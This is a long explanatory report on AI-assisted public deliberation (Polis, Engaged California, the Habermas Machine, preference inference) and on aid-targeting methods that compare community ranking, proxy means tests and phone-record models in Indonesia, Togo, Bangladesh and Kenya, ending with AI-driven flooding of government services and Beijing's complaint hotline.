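
The first statement wins a simple count, but the second ranks first under Polis's rule, which gives the 20 taxi supporters as much influence as the 80 Uber supporters. That may be sensible if the aim is a settlement both sides can accept.

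In 2015 a civic project called vTaiwan used Polis in a consultation on Uber. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues, 2026) reports that the data include 1,921 participants, 197 statements and about 50,000 votes. Officials then discussed the widely supported statements with Uber and the taxi industry, and rules introduced in 2016 allowed app-booked taxis that weren't painted yellow. But the dispute continued, and Uber suspended its service in early 2017 after Taiwan raised the fines for unlicensed operation. It returned two months later using licensed rental-car companies.

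Governments have since used Polis on a larger scale. More than 18,000 people took part in a Finnish consultation in 2024. Austria used it in 2022 to get feedback from about 6,000 people on recommendations drafted by its smaller climate assembly.

### What Engaged California changed

Polis is one of many tools now in use. The OECD sorts them into nine types: drafting information, making sense of comments, translation, transcription, virtual assistance, moderation, facilitation, simulation, and platforms designed for constructive debate. Making sense of comments, virtual assistance and translation were the most common among the 50 cases it examined from 22 countries. In 32 of the 50, the tool was part of a pilot or a one-off project.

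California is trying to make such consultation routine. Its programme, Engaged California, began in February 2025 with people affected by the January fires in Los Angeles. The state invited more than 3,000 people, according to the California Office of Data and Innovation's *LA wildfire survivors align on action plan to rebuild*, and Engaged California's *What we heard* reports that over 900 took part. The participants were not paid.

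Participants left 1,289 comments about their priorities. Engaged California's *LA aligns on recovery plans* describes how staff and outside experts used generative AI to turn these into 19 policy options. Residents then discussed the options online and voted on them. Burying power lines came first with 92% average support, and better water systems for firefighting came second with 87%. Residents cast 3,977 votes, or about 209 per option.

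The 92% is hard to interpret because the published description of the option doesn't include a price. People may well have supported burying power lines without having to consider what else the money could pay for. In *The Promise and Potential of Engaged California*, Weinberg (2025) praises the pilot's speed and civility but thinks brief written exchanges are generally not enough to resolve complex trade-offs. He works with Carnegie California, one of the programme's partners, so he had no obvious reason to play down its success.

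It is also hard to tell what the vote changed. The state lists official actions under each of the top five priorities, but one action listed under power lines is an executive order from March 2025. Residents were still setting the agenda until 16 May, according to Engaged California's *Surfacing top issues for rebuilding LA*, so the order can't have been a response to their vote. Officials would probably have sought some of the other listed items, such as $3 billion in federal assistance and loans, without the vote.

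In May 2026 the state opened the programme to all Californians, with AI as the topic. A language model lets staff ask questions about the comments in plain language and helps sort them for the final report, according to Government Technology. Over 2,700 people took part, fewer than one in 10,000 residents. The second phase consisted of live discussions in small groups. The California Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you on AI* explains that the plan was to draw these groups by lottery, but only from first-phase participants who had expressed interest. Such a lottery is fair to the volunteers but doesn't make them typical of California.

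The strongest support was for holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how AI can be used safely (Newsroom America, *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities*, 2026). The report came out in October 2026, so it is too early to judge its effect.

### The Habermas Machine

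Engaged California uses AI to organise what people have said. An experiment that Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues published in 2024 used it to draft what people might agree on. They named their system the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher of public debate. It works like this:

1. About five people each write down their opinion on a political question.
2. A language model drafts several statements that might express the group's common ground.
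3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select the best.
4. The group members rate the selected statements and write criticisms of the winner.
5. The language model uses the criticisms to write new versions, and the group votes again.

When the researchers compared the machine's statements with ones written by human mediators, participants preferred the machine's 56% of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points, roughly what would happen if four people in 100 switched sides on an evenly split question. The series of experiments had 5,734 participants in all. (OECD gives this as the size of the virtual citizens' assembly in which the team repeated the test, but the assembly was much smaller.)

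The human mediators were not professionals, so 56% is only a modest advantage over amateurs. The participants also never spoke to each other, so the experiment did not test whether five people who talked for an hour would have reached more agreement or liked each other better afterwards. The result is out of date as a measure of what AI can do, because the language model dated from 2022.

Later work used these methods outside the laboratory. In 2024 Andrew Konya and colleagues used language models and repeated online dialogues with about 138 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. The participants arrived at joint statements with at least 84% support on each side. That level of agreement is remarkable during the war in Gaza, though people who work for peace are more likely than most to look for common ground.

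Agreement isn't always a good sign either. The OECD warns that a model drafting consensus statements may simplify the debate and propose "central options" that don't reflect its complexity. Lequeu and colleagues cite research in which some models' summaries represented people's views much more proportionally than others'. A planner who reads only one summary won't know which views a different model would have kept.

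### Filling in missing votes

The Habermas Machine's third step is *preference inference*, which means predicting how people would vote on statements they haven't seen. In the experiment, participants soon saw the selected statements and could reject them. Large platforms may rely on the predictions alone, without giving people that chance.

In the Taiwanese consultation, the average participant voted on about 26 of the 197 statements. Polis replaces each missing vote with the average vote on that statement before it sorts people into groups. Larger consultations have far more missing votes. In one about the future of Europe, 54,421 people voted on an average of 16 out of 4,366 statements, so a model that filled in the missing votes would supply more than 99.6% of the total.

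A model that predicts missing votes accurately can still distort the result. Suppose 100 of 1,000 residents vote on a night bus, 70 in favour and 30 against. A model that knows nothing else about the other 900 will be right most often if it predicts that they are all in favour. If they resemble the people who voted, it will be right 70% of the time, but the completed table will show 97% support when actual support is 70%.

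Lequeu and colleagues looked for distortions of this kind in 14 consultations. They hid 15% of the votes, had several kinds of model predict them, and measured how often the predictions were right. They then checked three other things:

- Whether each statement's overall support in the completed table was statistically plausible given the actual votes. No model managed this for more than 95% of statements in any consultation.
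- How far the model misjudged support within political or demographic groups. Even for the best model, the error in the worst-judged group averaged about 22 percentage points.
- Whether people who had voted alike still formed the same groups. On a scale where 100 means identical groups and 0 means no more overlap than chance, the best average score was 23.

A model's accuracy was a poor guide to how much it distorted the results. The most accurate model ranked fifth or sixth on these three measures of distortion, and a slightly less accurate model based on the wording of statements distorted the results much less. More votes per person improved accuracy and reduced the errors within groups, but hardly changed the other two measures.

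Some of these figures may overstate the problem. The first check assumes that people who voted on a statement resemble those who didn't, which may be false if the platform chose who saw the statement. The second uses the worst group for each statement, whose error will tend to look large when there are few votes to test against. But an error half as large could still turn a narrow majority within a group into a minority.

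### Predicting budgets without any votes

Damle and Faltings (2025), in *LLMs for Resource Allocation*, removed the votes altogether. They used 24 small participatory budgeting exercises, each with about 75 voters and 10 or 20 projects, and asked three open language models to choose projects within the budget. In one version the models saw the votes. In another they saw only the voters' age, sex and education. In a third they read the votes as descriptions in ordinary language. The researchers compared the total support for the chosen projects with what a simple algorithm achieved using the actual votes:

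| What the models saw | Support, as a share of the algorithm's | Valid answers |
|---|---|---|
| The votes | 67% | 80% |
| Age, sex and education only | 68% | 72% |
| Votes described in words | 70% | 75% |

Damle and Faltings conclude that language models can infer what a community wants from basic facts about its members. Their result may instead mean that the models were bad at using votes. A short program that ranks projects by votes per dollar scores 100% by definition, while the models scored 67% with the same information. One model stopped after spending $137,000 of a $500,000 budget. Newer models would do this arithmetic far better, which might make the advantage of having the votes obvious.

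Even if its predictions were accurate overall, a model given only age, sex and education would have to make the same prediction for every 70-year-old woman with a degree. If most of these women want benches, it will predict benches even for one who campaigns for a skate park.

### Is a predicted vote still voice?

A predicted vote is an inference from other votes or personal traits, not something a person has told a public body. It is therefore closer to an estimate of demand from boarding records than to voice.

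A table with missing votes filled in may record that a particular resident voted for a night bus when they never voted, and whoever uses it next may not know which votes were actually cast. Defenders can point out that every survey also draws conclusions about people who never answered, but a survey result is an estimate for the whole group, such as about 70% of residents wanting the bus, with a margin of error. A city that needs only the total could report that estimate and leave the individual cells blank.

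Predicting people's votes misses what deliberation adds. If a model is trained on votes cast on Friday, before people deliberate, it will predict a shopkeeper's Friday vote even if deliberation would have changed his mind by Sunday. The prediction also can't provide the reason he would have given, or a parking problem that only he had noticed.

A predicted vote could become voice if the person saw it and had a real chance to correct it. Statements by AI agents that residents instruct to speak for them could also become voice, because giving instructions is a deliberate act. The OECD expects such agents in future. However, it says governments should not treat simulated citizens as a substitute for involving real ones. Lequeu and colleagues likewise say preference inference can only complement broad and representative participation.

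### Cost, size and follow-up

Deliberation is expensive. Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020, cost about £520,000 for 108 members, or nearly £5,000 each. AI can reduce some costs. Britain's government runs about 600 consultations a year, and one with 30,000 responses takes 25 analysts three months. Its AI tool, Consult, could save an estimated 75,000 hours a year. In tests on a Scottish consultation, Consult was good at identifying themes but did poorly at detecting when one was missing, which matters most for concerns that few people raised. AI also can't do much to reduce an assembly's main expenses, which are people's time, travel and accommodation.

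Self-selection is harder to fix with money, though money helps. Weinberg recommends stipends, childcare and flexible scheduling to help people with less spare time take part. Quotas can correct for differences organisers measure. Neither approach will bring in someone who throws away every letter from the council, so an assembly is probably best at representing people who would take part if it were made easy.

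A small panel can also be unrepresentative by chance. If residents are evenly split on an issue, a random panel of 30 could easily have anywhere from a third to two thirds of its members in favour. This is a serious objection to treating the panel's vote as a measure of public opinion, but a weaker one to using a panel to find workable options and explain the case for each, especially if a larger group then votes on them.

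The most damaging objection to deliberation is that governments can ignore the result. In the OECD's 2023 survey, fewer than one in three people thought their government would adopt the opinions expressed in a public consultation. President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's 150-member climate convention "without filter", but the government weakened or dropped many of them. The members later rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average.

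In 2017, 64% of the voting members of Ireland's citizens' assembly supported allowing abortion without restriction as to reason. Parliament called a referendum on removing the constitutional ban, and 66% of voters approved. The assembly had no more legal power than the French convention, but its recommendation led to a public vote that politicians couldn't quietly weaken.

A city can publish what it did with each recommendation and when, even for decisions that don't justify a referendum, such as most decisions about bus routes. A bill on the Engaged California programme became law in September 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 2103* (2026). The California Legislature's *AB 2103*, an analysis written before the bill passed, describes a requirement to report who took part in each deliberation, what they recommended, and what had happened to the previous year's recommendations. Such reports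 would make it easier to spot an official action that was presented as a response to a vote but came before it.

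## Behavioural data against community judgement in aid programmes

When usage records and a citizens' panel disagree about a bus route, researchers rarely have an independent way to tell which is right. Judgements about which households are poor enough for aid are easier to check. A formula and a village meeting can each rank the same households from poorest to richest, and researchers can then measure how much each household consumes and compare both rankings with the results.

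These rankings measure need rather than preference. Almost everybody would like free money, so aid programmes don't need to predict who wants it. Villagers at a ranking meeting also use voice in an unusual way, because they judge how badly off their neighbours are instead of asking for something themselves. A method that ranks need well could still be a poor guide to which park people prefer.

Rich countries can check incomes against tax records, but in poorer countries most people who need aid work informally and have no payslips. Governments there often use a *proxy means test*, a formula that estimates a household's poverty from assets and other observable traits, such as its type of roof or whether it has a motorbike. Newer programmes estimate poverty from how people use their phones, which is behavioural data in a fuller sense.

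### Three ways to choose in Indonesia

Indonesia's national cash programme missed an estimated 47% of poor households in 2005–06. Its lists of recipients caused so much anger that more than 2,000 village officials refused to take part. In *Targeting the Poor*, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2012) worked with the government to test other ways of choosing recipients in 640 villages. They picked one neighbourhood in each village, averaging about 54 households. The government fixed the number of recipients in advance, and each received 30,000 rupiah (about $3), slightly more than a day's wage.

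The researchers randomly assigned each neighbourhood to one of three methods:

- *Proxy means test.* Officials went door to door recording 49 traits. A formula based on earlier surveys turned these into an estimate of consumption per person.
- *Community ranking.* A facilitator hung a string across a room and labelled one end "poorest" and the other "most well-off". He drew cards with households' names in random order and asked villagers where each belonged.
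- *Hybrid.* Villagers ranked everyone, and officials then applied the formula to the households at the bottom. They checked one and a half times as many households as there were places.

A survey firm had measured the consumption of a sample of households shortly beforehand. The researchers counted an error if a household below a poverty line of about $2 per person per day, adjusted for local prices, got nothing, or if one above the line got the money.

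| | Proxy means test | Community ranking | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households wrongly included or excluded | 30% | 33% | 33% |
| Villagers who said the list left out a poor household | 57% | 38% | 59% |
| Complaints in the comment box, per neighbourhood | 1.7 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Complaints to the neighbourhood head | 4.3 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Neighbourhood heads who called the method appropriate | 57% | 94% | 76% |
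| Cost per neighbourhood, including villagers' time | $153 | $110 | $213 |

The formula was slightly more accurate than community ranking, but it missed 52% of the poor. Its three-point advantage was only weakly significant and came mostly from households near the poverty line. Among the very poorest, community ranking made no more errors than the formula. In a simulation of a larger programme paying 100,000 rupiah a month, the formula cut the poverty rate from 33.9% to 31.5% and community ranking cut it to 32.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

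A formula can compare households in different villages, which a meeting can't do, but the design made this ability useless by fixing the number of places in each neighbourhood. Without that limit, the formula's advantage would have been about six points.

The difference in satisfaction is much larger than the difference in accuracy. Satisfaction doesn't seem to depend on villagers attending the meeting themselves, because they were about as satisfied where only a few leaders had taken part. They may have valued knowing that local people had made the decision, or they may have preferred the resulting list. The experiment can't fully separate these explanations, although villagers wanted fewer changes to the lists that meetings produced.

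The hybrid was no more accurate than community ranking and prompted more complaints. It also cost more than either alternative.

### Whether local leaders favoured their relatives

The usual worry about letting a community choose who gets aid is *elite capture*, in which local leaders direct it to their friends and family. To test for this, Alatas and colleagues randomly restricted half of the meetings to at most seven people chosen by the neighbourhood head, mostly people like teachers and religious leaders. The other meetings were open to everyone. About 18% of households attended the restricted meetings and 48% attended the open ones.

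The error rates were almost the same. Leaders might have dominated the open meetings too, so the researchers checked who received money. Leaders and their relatives were about seven percentage points less likely to be on the list under community ranking than under the formula. Most of this difference disappeared when only leaders attended, but they still showed no sign of favouring their own families.

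This is good evidence against capture in a one-off programme that paid $3. It is weaker evidence about a programme that pays monthly for years, because leaders would have more to gain and more time to learn how to influence the meeting.

Tiredness may have been a bigger problem. Ranking took 1.7 hours on average, and the random order of the cards let the researchers compare the start of a meeting with the end. The error rate was about six percentage points lower for the first household than for the last, though this estimate is imprecise. At the start, villagers did at least as well as the formula.

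### Two definitions of poverty

These error rates all define poverty by consumption per person. Suppose a widow living alone consumes $2.10 a day, and each member of a family of six consumes $1.90. If the poverty line is $2 and a village meeting gives the last place in the programme to the widow, the researchers record two errors, one for including her and one for excluding the family. The villagers may know what both households consume and still think she is worse off, because she has nobody to support her if she falls ill.

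Alatas and colleagues therefore compared the final rankings with other measures of poverty as well. Before the experiment, they had asked villagers to rank some of their neighbours privately and to place themselves on a six-step ladder from poorest to richest. In this table, 1 means that two rankings are identical and 0 means that they are unrelated:

| Final ranking compared with | Proxy means test | Community ranking | Hybrid |
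|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption per person | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Neighbours' private rankings | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| The neighbourhood head's private ranking | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Households' ratings of themselves | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

The formula does better only in the first row. A meeting of neighbours would naturally agree with what neighbours say in private. The last row is more informative because people presumably know their own circumstances best.

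Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2010), in the working-paper version of *Targeting the Poor*, examined how villagers' idea of poverty differed from a measure based on consumption. Among households with the same consumption per person, community meetings ranked those headed by widows about 11 percentiles poorer. They ranked larger households as better off, perhaps because six people can share one stove. They also ranked households connected to local leaders as richer, which makes sense if those households can get help in a bad month.

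Ignorance doesn't seem to be the main reason villagers made more errors by the government's definition of poverty, because their private rankings contained information about consumption that the formula's 49 traits had missed. Some of the errors were probably mistakes rather than the result of a different definition, since villagers showed signs of tiredness. Prejudice against ethnic minorities doesn't seem to be the main reason either, since the meetings ranked them slightly poorer than other households with the same consumption.

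So "less accurate" here means less accurate at finding households with low consumption. Finding those households is a reasonable aim for a government that wants to reduce measured poverty, but choosing that aim is a value judgement, and a village that puts widows first has made a different one.

### Making people apply

Alatas and other colleagues later tested a third source of information, whether people would make the effort to apply. *Self-Targeting* (2016) describes their experiment in 400 Indonesian villages with a programme that offered much larger payments. In some villages, officials automatically screened households that might qualify. In others, people had to go to a registration site to apply. Both groups faced the same asset test.

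Recipients were substantially poorer where people had to apply. The researchers' model suggests this was mainly because better-off people expected to fail the test and didn't apply. Making it even harder to apply, for instance by moving the site further away, didn't improve the selection.

Filing a complaint and applying for aid both take effort. In New York, richer neighbourhoods tend to report problems faster, but in Indonesia the effort of applying deterred better-off people. The difference probably comes from what people expected to gain. Anyone can benefit from a repaired pavement, but a family with a car had little reason to queue for a payment it would almost certainly be refused.

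### Phone records in Togo

When the pandemic began, Togo had no register of poor households and no time to build one. In April 2020 its government launched Novissi, an emergency programme that people joined by dialling a number on a basic mobile phone. The first phase paid about 510,000 people around the capital, Lomé. The government used the voter register to select people with informal jobs, such as hairdressers and taxi drivers, because the lockdown had stopped many of them working.

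For the second phase, the government and the charity GiveDirectly wanted to reach the rural poor. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, describe how they helped choose recipients:

1. They used wealth estimates based on satellite images to find the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative areas.
2. They surveyed 8,915 phone users by phone in September 2020 and estimated each person's poverty with a proxy means test.
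3. With the respondents' consent, they matched these estimates to records of each person's phone use since March. The records included the timing of calls, the number of contacts, the phone masts used and mobile money payments, but not what anyone said.
4. They trained a model to predict the poverty estimate from about a thousand statistics on phone use, then applied it to all of the country's active subscribers.
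5. People who had registered to vote in the 100 cantons could sign up by phone, and the programme paid those with the lowest predicted consumption. It had enough money for 29% of those who registered.

The researchers then used survey data to estimate what share of the poorest 29% each method would miss. They did this for the rural programme and for an imaginary national one:

| Method | Poorest 100 cantons | Imaginary national programme |
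|---|---|---|
| Informal workers first, as in Lomé | 78% | 76% |
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger areas) | 61% | 55% |
| Phone records | 53% | 50% |
| Proxy means test with a full, current register | Not tested | 37% |

Phone records reduced these errors by 4% to 21% compared with paying everyone in the poorest areas. Compared with methods that need a full register, which Togo didn't have, they increased errors by between 9% (against an index of household assets) and 35% (against a proxy means test). The 35% figure probably overstates how much worse phone records are, because the proxy means test was fitted to the same survey the researchers used to judge it, and such formulas become less accurate over time.

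The phone model also became less accurate quickly. With a model and phone records from about 18 months earlier, the share of recipients who were truly poor fell by 10–14%, which almost eliminated the advantage over geographic targeting. Rules based on phone use may also encourage people to change how they use their phones.

The rural results are less certain than they look because the researchers trained and judged the phone model against a formula's estimate of poverty. They could not measure consumption itself in a 40-minute phone call. The 53% error rate therefore measures how often one proxy disagreed with another. The formula explained 48% of the variation in consumption nationally, but a similar formula built just for rural areas explained only 17%. In the national comparison, which used actual consumption, phone records did only slightly better than choosing the poorest cantons and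 slightly worse than a simple rule of paying farm workers first.

### Who Novissi couldn't reach

The figures in the table exclude people without phones. The programme paid by phone, so these people couldn't have received the money under any of these methods unless they borrowed one, which some could do because each person needed only their own SIM card. In 2018–19, 65% of Togolese adults in the survey owned a phone. In rural areas, 71% of men did but only 33% of women. Households that gave surveyors a phone number consumed $2.56 per person per day, compared with $1.75 for those that didn't, so the missing households were poorer on average.

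Many phone owners also missed out. Only about 40% of voters in the eligible cantons tried to register. Of everyone who tried, 72% succeeded, after four attempts on average. More than a quarter of registrations came from SIM cards with no record of recent use, so the model had no usage data to score.

Registration partly helped target the aid, because people who tried to register were poorer than average. But registering on a phone menu also required basic reading skills, a barrier more likely to exclude poor people than rich ones. The model's fairness checks found no significant bias against women, but they covered only households with phone records, so they couldn't detect the effect of women owning fewer phones.

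*Using Mobile Phone and Satellite Data to Target Togo's Emergency Cash Transfer*, a summary by the poverty research network J-PAL, concludes that phone data shouldn't replace traditional methods when there is time and data to use them. That seems right for Togo, where the government's realistic alternative to phone data in 2020 was to target aid by location.

### Phone records against neighbours in Bangladesh

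Together, the Indonesian and Togolese studies suggest that a good proxy means test finds low-consumption households better than either neighbours or phone records do. They don't show whether neighbours or phone records are better. The Indonesian study had no phone data and the Togolese study had no village meetings, and their error rates aren't comparable because the countries, poverty lines and numbers of recipients differed.

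In *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025) directly compared a proxy means test, phone records and community meetings in southern Bangladesh, which they believe nobody had done before. They measured the consumption of 5,006 households in 180 neighbourhoods and obtained phone records for 94% of them. In each neighbourhood, 12 to 25 residents met to identify the poorest fifth of households. Of the poorest 21% of households, the proxy means test identified 52%, phone records 32% and the meetings 26%. Random selection would have identified 21%.

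Phone records therefore did better than community judgement, but both were much closer to chance than to the formula. When the researchers asked people to rate their neighbours privately, the ratings identified 31%, about the same as phone records. Perhaps some of what individuals know doesn't come up in meetings, or residents speak less freely in front of each other.

As in Indonesia, the meetings were more likely to choose widows and widowers than their consumption alone would predict. The meetings may have used a different idea of poverty, but their choices matched people's views of their own wealth no better than phone records did, and the proxy means test matched those views better than either. The Indonesian finding that communities capture how poor people feel they are may not hold everywhere.

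The timing may have put the meetings at a disadvantage. The researchers measured consumption in March 2023 but held the meetings in November, so residents who correctly noticed that a family had become poorer over the summer would have been scored as less accurate. In Indonesia, the average gap between the survey and the selection was 44 days. The phone records ran from March to July, and the phone model, unlike the residents, had been trained to predict the March figures.

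Households without phones were less of a problem than in Togo, because they made up only 4% of the sample and were no poorer than the rest.

### When a cheaper method is better

A less accurate method can still do more good if it leaves more money for the poor. The proxy means test in Bangladesh cost about $1.25 per household screened and the meetings cost $2.33, plus set-up costs. Once the phone model existed, scoring another household cost almost nothing.

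Aiken and colleagues used a standard formula to compare the benefits, in which the value of an extra dollar falls with the cube of a household's consumption. A dollar is then worth eight times as much to someone who consumes $2 a day as to someone who consumes $4. They scored each method by its share of the benefit that perfect, free information would have produced. With $5 million to spend and 100,000 households to screen, the proxy means test achieved 58.5%, phone records 45.1% and community meetings 38.8%. For Novissi, where surveys cost more per household, phone records scored slightly higher than the proxy means test (68.1% against 65.7%), although this comparison left out households without phones.

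Whether phone records or a proxy means test does more good depends mainly on the budget per household screened. Bangladesh has about 41 million households, and surveying them all for a proxy means test at $4 each, a typical cost elsewhere, would cost $164 million. Some of its national cash programmes have budgets of only $10 million. At $4 per survey, phone records do more good in Bangladesh when the budget is below about $15 per household screened. Aiken and colleagues estimate that phone records would be the best method for up to 30% of countries' social assistance programmes.

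This calculation values a payment only by the recipient's consumption. It leaves out the benefit of choosing a widow whom her neighbours consider worse off than her spending suggests, or of producing a list that people accept. Those were the main advantages of community ranking in Indonesia, where it was also cheaper than the formula.

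## How residents and officials respond to the rule

When Togo chose aid recipients from phone records in 2020, people did not know while using their phones that their calls would affect who was chosen. If such a programme ran every year, people would learn which phone habits made them more likely to receive aid, and some would change theirs. Economists call this problem *Goodhart's law*, after Charles Goodhart: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure.

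The problem is more serious when the signal is easier to change. Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues tested this in Indonesia, where the government added a question about flat-screen televisions to its poverty census in randomly chosen provinces. Six months later, households in those provinces reported fewer televisions, though the difference soon faded. Television sales hadn't changed, probably because hiding a television from a surveyor is much easier than going without one.

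### Paying people to use their phones differently

Phone use is in between, since people can change it but only with some effort. Digital lenders in Kenya use records of phone use to decide who gets a loan. One fraudster studied a lender's decisions using 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a day and vanished. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) measured how much effort it takes people to change their phone use, by recruiting 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi to install an app that recorded things like the number of calls they made. It used the results to build formulas that are harder to game.

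The experiment ran in weekly rounds:

1. In some weeks, everyone who uploaded their data got the same payment whatever they did, so the researchers could observe natural phone use.
2. In other weeks, the app rewarded or penalised one randomly chosen behaviour. For example, it might pay 12 shillings (about 12 cents) for each incoming call. The responses showed how hard each behaviour was to change.
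3. The researchers then built two kinds of formula for guessing a trait such as income. The standard kind assumed that people would carry on as before, and the robust kind allowed for the changes that the formula itself would cause.
4. Finally, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if it guessed that they had a certain trait, such as a high income. Some people saw only the offer. Others also saw the formula and a calculator for working out their earnings.

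The robust method predicts each behaviour like this:

`observed behaviour = natural behaviour + reward per unit / cost of changing it`

The model assumes that each further change in behaviour takes more effort than the last, so people stop when the reward no longer justifies the effort. In the training data, people with higher incomes made more calls and sent fewer texts. The standard formula therefore paid 0.625 cents for each outgoing call and deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent. The estimated difficulty of changing behaviour was 0.48 for calls and 0.035 for texts, so a typical person would make about one extra call and send 11 fewer texts a week.

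If everyone held back exactly 11 texts, the researchers could add them back, but people differ in how easily they can game a formula. Those at the 90th percentile of this ability find it about twice as easy as those at the 10th, so someone who sends few texts may have a high income or may be good at gaming the formula. The robust method therefore gives less weight to behaviours that are easy to change. It cut the deduction per text to 0.107 cents but kept most of the payment per call, at 0.542 cents.

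This table shows the typical error in the payments, meaning how far they were from what people's actual traits would have earned them, averaged over all the traits:

| | Standard formula | Robust formula |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has a reason to change (training data) | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| People know which trait earns money | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| People also see the formula | $4.64 | $4.13 |

The robust formula was slightly less accurate than the standard one when nobody had a reason to change their behaviour, but its error was 11% lower when people could see the formula. Publishing the standard formula raised its error by 23%. Publishing the robust formula would raise the error by only 9% compared with keeping the standard one secret. Secrecy worked fairly well because people guessed badly. Most of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the wrong direction when people couldn't see the formula,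 but about three quarters went in the direction that benefited them when they could.

These results are averages over many traits. For income alone, the robust formula's advantage was 5%, which could easily be due to chance. Phone use also explained only about 3% of the variation in income, so neither formula identified people with high incomes well. The stakes were also low, and people would presumably try harder and share more tips if several months of aid depended on the result.

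The usual alternative is to keep the formula secret and retrain it on new data when it starts to fail. In one of the researchers' simulations, retraining alternated between bad formulas, because each new one was trained on behaviour that the previous one had distorted. They chose the numbers in that simulation to illustrate a severe case. In simulations based on the Kenyan data, about four rounds of retraining came close to the robust method, but further rounds made the results worse again.

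### When AI writes the letter

Residents can also change what they say to a public body, and AI has made this much easier. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) define *agentic flooding* as a surge in the number or complexity of requests, caused by AI agents, that strains a public service. They count ordinary chatbots as agents if they can use tools such as web search.

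A search across 12 countries, aided by language models, found 2,288 services to consider. A service counted as a potential case only if AI could plausibly have made requests easier, demand had changed in a way consistent with that, and an official or another reputable source had blamed AI. This left 84 potential cases in 11 jurisdictions, and government officials had blamed AI in 58 of them.

Some German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, largely attribute a 55% rise in cases in 2025 to AI-generated claims. Some of the letters were more than 4,000 pages long. In Brazil, people have tried to claim disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates. Most of the other cases involve people acting in good faith. In 87% of cases, AI wrote text and people did everything else themselves, so the largest effects of software that completes whole applications may be yet to come.

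The dataset can't show how common flooding is or how much of it AI caused. Some of the surges began before ChatGPT's release in 2022, and officials who expect AI-written letters may blame AI too readily. On the other hand, a letter can show signs that AI wrote it, but a short online form looks the same whether a person or AI filled it in. Schmitz and colleagues think they have probably undercounted for reasons like this.

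When submissions flood in, their number becomes weaker evidence of what people want. Ten thousand individually written letters against a bus lane used to mean that ten thousand people cared enough to spend an evening writing, but now they may have spent only a minute. The number matters less when a complaint is about a fact, such as a pothole, because an inspector can check it however many letters arrive.

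### What effort used to show

The economists Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser argued in 1982 that a programme can sometimes reach the right people by putting applicants through an *ordeal*, such as a long queue or a tedious form. The ordeal wastes time, but people who have little to gain won't bother with it.

Suppose three tenants are thinking about complaining to the city:

| | No heating, low pay | No heating, high pay | Draughty window, high pay |
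|---|---|---|---|
| Time they would spend on a complaint | 6 hours | 6 hours | 1 hour |
| Value of an hour to them | $5 | $40 | $40 |
| Most they would pay to complain | $30 | $240 | $40 |
| Complain if it takes 3 hours? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Complain if AI cuts this to 5 minutes? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Complain if the city then adds a $45 fee? | No | Yes | No |

Suppose two tenants have no heating, one of them low-paid, and a third has a draughty window. When complaining takes three hours, only the two without heating do it. When AI makes complaining easy, the third complains too, and the city can no longer assume that whoever complains has a serious problem. The city could charge a fee to complain, but any fee high enough to put off the tenant with the draughty window would also put off the low-paid tenant with no heating.

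Requiring people to spend time can also be unfair, because a parent with two jobs may not have three hours and someone who reads poorly may need ten. Ordeals can also be longer than necessary. When Indonesian applicants had to travel further to register, the selection didn't improve. Where richer neighbourhoods report problems faster, as in New York, effort partly reflects know-how. AI could narrow that gap by helping people who have never written to an official.

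Some of the new claims come from people who were already eligible. Schmitz and colleagues note that many governments budget for benefits on the assumption that some eligible people won't claim. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, for example, bases its budgets on past take-up. If AI helps those people claim, spending will rise, but only because the benefits are reaching the people they were meant for.

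Governments under pressure will probably try fees and other obstacles first, because they are quick to introduce. Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests, and Japanese authorities blocked some internet addresses from submitting comments to a consultation. Schmitz and colleagues expect such obstacles to stop most flooding. They warn, however, that these measures also deter poorer people and those less comfortable with computers, and may do little against organised campaigns. In 21 of the 84 cases, governments had instead introduced their own AI tools, such as ones to analyse public comments.

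One recommendation is to link the most exposed services to digital identity, so that a city can limit how many requests each person makes. With a limit of, say, five requests a year, each request would leave a resident with one fewer to use on something else. That would restore some of the lost information, and the limit would be the same whatever a resident's income. It wouldn't address 4,000-page letters, however, and it would still be hard on a tenant whose building has six problems.

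### Beijing's 12345 hotline

Officials also respond to a signal, especially when their careers depend on it. In 2017 a Beijing resident repeatedly called 12345, the city's hotline, about a blocked storm drain. For over two weeks, the urban management bureau and the township each said it was the other's job, and the township cleared the drain only after her complaint spread on social media. Li, Zeng and Liu (2026) argue in *From Buck-Passing to Rapid Response* that the officials acted rationally, because anyone who stepped in risked becoming responsible for the problem and city leaders couldn't easily check who was at fault.

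In 2019 the city introduced *Jiesu Jiban*, or "swift response to public complaints". Li and colleagues describe the system, as do Habich-Sobiegalla, Zheng and Pluemmer, in *Temporal governance and accountability costs of Beijing's digital citizen request system*. It works like this:

1. A resident calls or writes online. An operator records the request under one of 2,245 detailed categories.
2. An operator or an AI system sends the request to the bodies responsible. If a case needs several of them, one has to take the lead, and a delay counts against all of them.
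3. Officials have two hours to deal with the most urgent cases, 24 hours for problems with heating, water, gas or electricity, and seven days for most other requests. Complicated cases can take up to 30 days.
4. The hotline calls the resident back to ask whether anyone got in touch, whether the problem is solved and how satisfied they are. China Daily reports that the hotline centre has piloted a robot to make these calls.
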